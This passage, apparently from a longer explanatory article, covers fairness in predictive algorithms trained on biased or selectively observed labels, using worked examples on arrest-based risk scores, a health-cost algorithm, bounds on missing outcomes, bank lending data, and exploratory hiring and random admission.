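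Their main example is a model that uses past arrests and neighbourhood to predict new arrests. Suppose the police make arrests for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. One person from each neighbourhood has two past arrests, so the first has probably committed four offences and the second eight. If everyone's future number of offences is halfway between their past number and an average of six, the first will commit five and the second seven.

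| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offences that lead to arrest | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Future offences | 5 | 7 |
| Future arrests | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but a judge who uses it to predict crime will consider the wrong person more dangerous. Without the neighbourhood, the model would give both people the same score, which is still wrong but a smaller error.

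The result depends on neighbourhood having little effect on crime itself. In the appendix to their preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyse a model in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, then among people with the same past arrests, living in a heavily policed area is always associated with more future arrests and less future crime. In the version they simulated, these two associations no longer have opposite signs once the direct effect of neighbourhood on behaviour exceeds about 0.09.

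Dropping an input helps when its correct weight and the weight the model learns from the biased label have opposite signs, but it can also help when the signs match. In the linear case, their theorem implies that dropping an input helps whenever its correct weight is less than half the learned weight. Suppose a model trained on arrests adds 10 points for living in a heavily policed area. If the correct figure is 4, using the input causes an error of 6 points and dropping it causes an error of 4, so the court should drop it. If the correct figure is 6, the court should keep it.

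Whether dropping the neighbourhood improves predictions of new crimes depends on how reoffending differs between heavily policed areas and elsewhere, which the court does not know. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, using real data on new arrests but simulated data on new crimes. Dropping the neighbourhood improved the predictions when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and worsened them when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to do so.

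The rule is easier to apply in Isley and colleagues' experiment because they knew that the injected bias depended on gender, and the rubric covered almost everything the officers considered. Once a model has the rubric features, adding gender should therefore do little to improve its predictions of applicants' true scores but a lot to improve its predictions of the biased ones.

### Replacing the label

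The most direct solution is to choose a better label to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick White patients.

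As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers to find other variables to predict, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The changes reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Optum, the company that sold the algorithm, nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion misleading, because doctors were also supposed to use their own judgement when choosing patients.

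The study also led to Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which tells other organisations to begin by defining what an ideal algorithm would predict. According to Medical Device Network, the playbook's researchers also found that an index that about 80 per cent of US hospitals used to sort emergency patients by urgency performed poorly for Black patients.

A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, also found that the choice of label mattered. Among patients identified as high-risk by their predicted costs, Black and White patients differed significantly on a measure of how readily a model can learn about each group. The difference was not statistically significant when high-risk patients were identified by their predicted number of active chronic conditions instead.

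Hospitals that can only predict costs may still be able to improve their predictions by dropping inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two cost models on a synthetic version of the 2019 data. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described patients' current health, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had.

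Replacing the label was possible here because hospitals record illness as well as spending. Universities and employers rarely have an alternative label. Nobody records what each applicant deserved, and first-year marks, for example, are selective labels because they exist only for students who were admitted.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for some people and using it to decide which inputs to drop, even if there are too few cases to train a model. For example, a university could ask independent reviewers to reassess a random sample of past applications. If applicants with term-time jobs did much better with the reviewers than with the committee, the university would know not to let a model learn the committee's treatment of them.

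## What can be learned without a valid instrument?

In the interview example, the officer accepted half of group 1, and 80 per cent of the people he accepted succeeded. For every 100 applicants from the group, the university knows of 40 successes and 10 failures, but it doesn't know how the other 50 would have done. If all 50 would have failed, the group's success rate is 0.4, and if all would have succeeded, it is 0.9. A more lenient colleague could help narrow this range, but many institutions have no such instrument.

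The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind around 1990. They come from splitting the success rate into two parts:

P(Y\* = 1) = P(D = 1)P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0)P(Y\* = 1 | D = 0).

The university can calculate every term except the last, which must lie between 0 and 1. The range is therefore as wide as the share of people the officer rejected, and more records of the same kind will not narrow it. In group 0, where he accepted everyone, the rate is 0.6. Because 0.6 is within the range for group 1, the university cannot tell which group would do better. A model trained on accepted applicants would nevertheless predict a rate 20 percentage points higher for group 1.

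Even a wide range of possible success rates can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the university gains a point for every correct decision and loses a point for every mistake. If it accepts everyone from group 1, the worst case is a success rate of 0.4, and it loses 0.2 points per applicant. If it rejects everyone, the worst case is a success rate of 0.9, and it loses 0.8 points per applicant. A university that wants to limit its worst-case loss should therefore accept them. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) derive the general rule in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule is to accept if the midpoint of the range, here 0.65, is above one half.

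### What to assume about rejected people

Rambachan and colleagues narrow the range by limiting how much rejected people can differ from accepted people with the same recorded inputs. Let δ be the success rate of the rejected minus that of the accepted. Then

P(Y\* = 1 | Z, S) = P(Y = 1 | Z, S, D = 1) + δP(D = 0 | Z, S).

In group 1 the true δ is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The university does not know δ but may be willing to assume that δ lies between two limits.

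| Assumption about rejected applicants in group 1 | Their success rate | Success rate of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| They would do no better than accepted applicants | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| They would also do at least half as well | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| They would do equally well | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A narrow range is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The second row requires only the assumption that the officer's interviews did not mislead him. The range in the third row barely contains the true rate. If the rejected applicants' success rate had been 0.3, the true rate for the group would have been 0.55, which is outside that range. The last row uses the assumption behind weighting accepted people by their recorded inputs, and its single answer is wrong.

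Lenders can sometimes use a related outcome instead. A bank cannot see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid its loan, but it may see whether she defaulted on a credit card. Suppose the two outcomes match for 90 per cent of accepted borrowers, and the bank assumes the same is true of rejected applicants. Suppose also that 5 per cent of rejected applicants defaulted on a card. Their loan default rate would be highest if all the mismatches were people who would default only on the loan, which gives 5 + 10 = 15 per cent. It would be lowest if everyone who defaulted on a card would have repaid the loan. Those people would make up half of the mismatches, and the other half, 5 per cent of rejected applicants, would default only on the loan. The loan default rate is therefore between 5 and 15 per cent.

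### Loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied their bounds to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2 per cent of those loans defaulted within five months. The other applicants had no recorded outcome because the bank had turned them down or they had declined its offer.

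The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan were between one and Γ times as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded inputs. They compared a conventional score, trained on borrowers, with a cautious score that uses the upper end of the range when Γ = 2. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applicants, switching to the cautious score would change the decision on 10.1 per cent of all applications.

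The ranking changes because the upper end depends on how often the bank funded similar people. Suppose 80 per cent of one kind of applicant got a loan, and 2 per cent of those borrowers defaulted. Only 20 per cent of another kind got a loan, and 1.8 per cent of those borrowers defaulted. With Γ = 2, the upper end is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 per cent for the first kind and 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 per cent for the second, so the second kind now looks riskier.

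Caution can therefore bring past discrimination back into the score. If the bank was prejudiced and so rarely lent to the second kind of applicant, it has few outcomes for them, and the cautious score penalises them for that gap in the bank's records. In Kallus and Zhou's example, a group's past exclusion similarly led to a higher cut-off.

The bounds can also test a claim about fairness, such as whether a score is less accurate for poorer applicants. Among borrowers, the mean squared error of a conventional score was about 24 per cent higher for people with below-median incomes (0.169) than for people with above-median incomes (0.136). The ranges of possible errors for the two groups overlap only when Γ reaches 1.69. The disparity could therefore be absent among all applicants only if some people without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

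This figure is demanding because the ranges first touch when the missing outcomes are as bad as possible for the richer group and as good as possible for the poorer one. If Γ were 1.69 for both groups, the errors would probably rise together and a gap would remain. But the result depends on the measure. The score ranked defaulters above other borrowers about equally well in both income groups, so by that measure there was little disparity to explain. The errors are also surprisingly large, since predicting that nobody will default gives an error of only 0.02 when the default rate is 2 per cent. The comparison between groups is therefore more informative than the size of either error.

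### Is there a fairer rule that is just as accurate?

This question has practical importance in American employment law. An employer whose selection procedure has a disparate impact must show that the procedure is necessary for the job, and even then the procedure is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, by Yiqi Liu, Francesca Molinari and Amilcar Velez, examines when an investigator can prove that such an alternative exists even though some outcomes are missing.

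Each decision rule has an error in group 0, an error in group 1 and a level of unfairness. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule with the same inputs improves one of these measures without worsening another. If a rule is not on the frontier, there is an alternative that is less discriminatory or more accurate and no worse on the other measures.

Their method covers one important case without any assumption about how past officials chose whom to accept. In this case, the outcome has two values, accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and fairness is statistical parity. Parity is easy to calculate because acceptance rates do not depend on outcomes. To compare accuracy, the investigator fills in every missing outcome as if the current rule were right about that person. This is the hardest possible test for an alternative rule, because the alternative is then wrong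 wherever the two rules disagree about someone with a missing outcome. If the alternative is still more accurate, it would be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes were.

Suppose a university's current rule accepts 50 per cent of group 0 and 30 per cent of group 1. It rejects everyone who applies with a portfolio instead of an exam result, and these applicants make up 10 per cent of group 0 and 20 per cent of group 1. In the past, officers accepted 60 per cent of portfolio applicants, and 90 per cent of those accepted succeeded. Of every 100 past portfolio applicants, the university knows that 54 succeeded and 6 failed, and it assumes that the 40 it rejected would have failed.

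On that assumption, rejecting all 100 produces 54 mistakes and accepting them all produces 46. Accepting them therefore reduces the error rate by at least 0.8 percentage points in group 0 and 1.6 in group 1. It also narrows the gap in acceptance rates from 20 percentage points to 10. The university can identify this fairer and more accurate alternative without knowing what would have happened to the rejected applicants.

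If only 80 per cent of the accepted portfolio applicants had succeeded, rejecting all portfolio applicants would have produced 48 mistakes and accepting them all would have produced up to 52, so the proof would fail. In general, changing the decision about one kind of applicant is certain to improve accuracy only if the recorded outcomes that contradict the current decision make up more than half of that kind. The test therefore cannot detect a bad rule if the institution accepted fewer than half of every kind of applicant. In the interview example, a rule that rejected all of group 1 would pass, because only 40 of every 100 applicants are recorded successes, although 60 would succeed.

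When an alternative passes the test, Liu, Molinari and Velez can also construct the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement for both groups. This requires both recorded successes and recorded failures among every kind of applicant. Their October 2026 draft does not yet include a statistical test for this case or an application to real data.

The investigator can learn much more if past officials relied only on recorded inputs and accepted some people of every kind. The investigator can then weight the accepted people to represent everyone, estimate the frontier for any measure of accuracy or fairness, and test statistically whether a better rule exists. In this test, all achievable combinations of the two errors and the unfairness form a solid shape, and all results at least as good as the current rule's form a box. If the shape and the box meet only at the current rule's result, no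 better rule exists. As with any weighting of this kind, the result would be invalid if officials had also relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews.

### How strong would an unrecorded factor have to be?

Unrecorded factors can also hide unfairness from an investigator who has everyone's outcomes. Suppose judges give Black and white defendants the same average sentence for the same recorded offence, but the court's database omits aggravating circumstances, which add 10 months to a sentence and are 20 percentage points more common among the white defendants. The omitted-variable formula then implies that the judges give Black defendants 2 months more than white defendants in the same circumstances.

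Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Here, a factor could hide a penalty of 2 months if its effect on sentences, multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the groups, came to 2 months. Altonji and colleagues similarly calculated how strong selection would have to be to explain away the benefits of Catholic schools.

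*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to counterfactual fairness. A score is counterfactually fair if a person would have received the same score had they belonged to another group. Unlike irrelevance in prediction, this definition allows the person's other inputs to change too, since a different race might have led to different schooling and grades.

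One of their examples is a model that predicts American law students' first-year marks from their earlier grades and an admission test. To make the score fair, the model removes the estimated effect of race from the grades and test results and uses only what is left. The researchers then supposed that an unrecorded factor affected both. They increased the correlation it caused and calculated how much the "fair" score would change if a student's race changed.

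The score became somewhat less fair as the correlation grew, but it remained fairer than two conventional models, one with race as an input and one without. The researchers found the same pattern when they predicted health from job satisfaction in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service.

These results are less reassuring than they look. The researchers measured the unfairness of the conventional models by how far their predictions were from the fair model's, rather than by how much those predictions would change with a person's race, so the comparison does not apply the same measure to both kinds of model. The analysis also leaves out the most dangerous kind of unrecorded factor, one that is related to the sensitive attribute itself, as support at home is related to private schooling. A factor such as tutoring, which may raise both grades and test results, does little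 harm if it is equally common in every racial group. A change of race would then alter a student's test result and the model's prediction of it by the same amount, provided the model's equations have the right form.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for such factors. They divide the difference between groups into a direct effect of the attribute, an indirect effect through inputs that the attribute influences, and a spurious effect from common causes. They calculate the possible range of each effect if the unrecorded factor is no stronger than some limit, which they also call Γ. They can then train a model to keep unfairness below a chosen level even in the worst case.

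For an attribute with two values, this Γ limits how much knowing the unrecorded factor could change the odds that someone belongs to a group. In the first school example, 80 per cent of private-school pupils and 30 per cent of public-school pupils had strong support at home. If half of all pupils attend each type of school, the odds of private schooling are 1 to 1 overall, 8 to 3 for pupils with strong support and 2 to 7 for the others. The larger change is by a factor of 3.5, so an analysis that set Γ to 2 would exclude the true odds.

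The university does not know this factor, but it can use recorded inputs as a guide. If 80 per cent of private-school pupils and 20 per cent of public-school pupils come from richer families, income changes the odds of private schooling by a factor of 4. A limit of 3.5 for an unrecorded factor would be quite reasonable.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) find the causal diagrams that fit the data, discard those that contradict what experts know, and calculate which effects are possible under the rest. They do this without setting a limit on the unrecorded factors. They applied the method to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. African-American defendants had higher scores, which the researchers attribute to a spurious effect, meaning one that runs through common causes. In their illustrative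 diagram, birthplace is such a cause because it is related to both race and the score. The diagram does not show whether a court should tolerate such a gap. The researchers also found that being older directly lowered the score.

Small errors in the data can overturn a finding of fairness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fair algorithms. Every dataset had at least one of three problems: labels that only approximate the true outcome, missing people or outcomes, and other policies of the institution that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan.

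Researchers trained models to satisfy a fairness criterion and calculated how unfair the models could really be. In a dataset on incomes, a model that satisfied equalised odds could be maximally unfair if 5 per cent of the labels were wrong and 5 per cent of the population was missing from the data.

A small amount of missing data can greatly distort equalised odds because the measure compares small groups. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people, including 400 women with high incomes, and a model correctly identifies 80 per cent of high earners of either sex. If 5 per cent of the population is missing from the dataset, about 526 people are missing. In the worst case, all of them are women with high incomes whom the model would fail to identify as high earners. The model would then identify only 320 of 926 such women, or 35 per cent, while the rate for men would still be 80 per cent.

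The missing people are unlikely to be so one-sided, so Fawkes and colleagues recommend adding assumptions that suit each case. They advise investigators to start with few assumptions in order to see which later ones determine the answer. Across the datasets, statistical parity was the most robust criterion, because it does not depend on outcomes, and predictive parity was the most fragile. This robustness is a practical reason to use statistical parity when the labels are poor, but it does not make it the right definition of fairness.

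### Accepting people in order to learn

An institution can also collect some of the missing outcomes by admitting a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Suppose 1,000 people from group 1 apply, and the officer rejects 500 of them as before. The university then admits 50 of those 500 at random, and 20 succeed. The estimated success rate among the rejected is 0.4, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.54. This narrows the range for the whole group from 0.4–0.9 to about 0.53–0.67, so the university can conclude that most of the group would succeed.

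Random acceptance also makes the assumption behind weighting true by design. Liu, Molinari and Velez point out that if a rule accepts each person with a probability that depends only on recorded inputs, the people it accepts are representative of others with the same inputs. The probability must be above zero for everyone.

Without such variation, retraining a model can reinforce its mistakes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example. Suppose every applicant would repay a loan, but a bank lends only to the 10 per cent who have high incomes. When the bank retrains its model on these borrowers, all of whom repaid, the model learns as strong a link between high income and repayment as its design allows. If it were trained on every applicant's outcome, it would find no link.

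One proposed remedy is for institutions that keep a strict cut-off. A bank, for example, would train its model on the real outcomes of the people it accepted and the worst plausible outcomes of the people it rejected, using past records to narrow what is plausible. In a lending simulation, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome.

In another 2026 paper, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo study exploration. They first show why an institution cannot judge its fairness from accepted people alone. Equal opportunity, for example, always appears to hold among them, because their acceptance rate is 100% in every group.

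If the institution fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, its mistakes about rejected people distort the result. Let r be the share of a group that it rejects, and let e be the average prediction for those people minus their true success rate. For the difference in success rates between groups,

measured gap = true gap + r₁e₁ − r₀e₀.

In the interview example, the university might predict 0.8 for the rejected applicants in group 1, whose true rate is 0.4. Then r₁e₁ = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and r₀ is zero because the university rejected nobody from group 0. It would measure a gap of 20 percentage points where there is none. The university can reduce this error by predicting better or by rejecting fewer people, and both are reasons to explore.

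Their algorithm encourages exploration that makes its predictions about rejected people more reliable. In partly simulated environments, where decisions also changed people's future circumstances, it was about as fair and successful as an algorithm with access to every outcome. The theory assumes that decisions depend only on recorded inputs. This assumption is reasonable for an algorithm's own decisions, but not for earlier decisions by officers who held interviews.

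Choosing people entirely at random is wasteful if the institution already knows a lot about some of them. Suppose an employer has hired 400 graduates of one university, of whom 60 per cent did well, and only 5 from another, of whom 2 did well. The estimated success rates are 0.6 and 0.4, with standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.22. If the employer adds two standard errors to each estimate as a bonus for what it could learn, the scores become 0.65 and 0.84, so it hires from the second university next. If the success rate there is still 0.4 after 100 hires, the bonus will have shrunk, the score will be about 0.5, and the employer will go back to hiring from the first university.

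Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman applied this idea to a large company's records in *Hiring as Exploration*. Their algorithm chose whom to interview for professional jobs and gave higher scores to applicants whose outcomes were more uncertain. The people it chose were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those the company's staff had chosen. A conventional algorithm also improved hiring rates, but it chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The label was a job offer or hire, which is the company's decision, so the result does not show whether its interviewers were fair.

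When data are lacking, a cautious bank uses the pessimistic end of the range, which harms the kinds of people it has rarely accepted, while an exploring employer uses the optimistic end, which helps such people.

### Who pays for the experiment?

In the admissions example, 30 of the 50 randomly admitted students fail. If places are limited, the loss is greater, because 50 applicants whom the officer preferred are turned away. About 40 of them would have succeeded, compared with 20 of those who replace them. Liu, Molinari and Velez prove, under certain conditions, that a rule that randomises its decisions cannot be on the fairness-accuracy frontier, so randomising now to improve later decisions means accepting some loss today.

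The university can reduce this loss by randomising only among applicants close to the cut-off, where it has little reason to prefer one to another. It would then learn little about applicants far below the cut-off, who may include most of those it has misjudged. Giving every applicant a small chance of admission would provide more information but increase the loss.

Who bears the risk matters as much as its size. A job applicant who gets an unexpected chance usually benefits, even if the job does not work out. A borrower who defaults may be left with debts and a damaged credit record, while the bank and later applicants benefit from what the bank learned. If the bank explores mostly by lending to a group it used to exclude, that group also bears most of the defaults. The bank could limit the harm by starting with small loans and forgiving part of the debt if the borrower defaults.

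Releasing dangerous defendants at random would put other people at risk without their consent, so a court is much less free to experiment. Random fraud checks, like those on Dutch students, also burden innocent people, but they spread the burden more evenly than a risk score does.

Applicants might reasonably object to being part of an experiment, particularly if they cannot get a job or a loan elsewhere. An institution should at least tell them that chance plays a part and have someone independent review the risks. But if a university refuses to experiment and its officer goes on rejecting the same people, any mistake harms those people and the university never finds out. A lottery among applicants with similar records can be easier to defend than an interviewer's unrecorded impression, as it already is for oversubscribed schools.

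An exploration bonus is harder to defend if it depends on race or sex, because two applicants with the same record would get different scores. A bonus for any unfamiliar university or career path avoids this, but it helps an excluded group only if its members have unfamiliar records.

Random acceptance does not correct biased labels, and it produces no outcomes for people who never applied.
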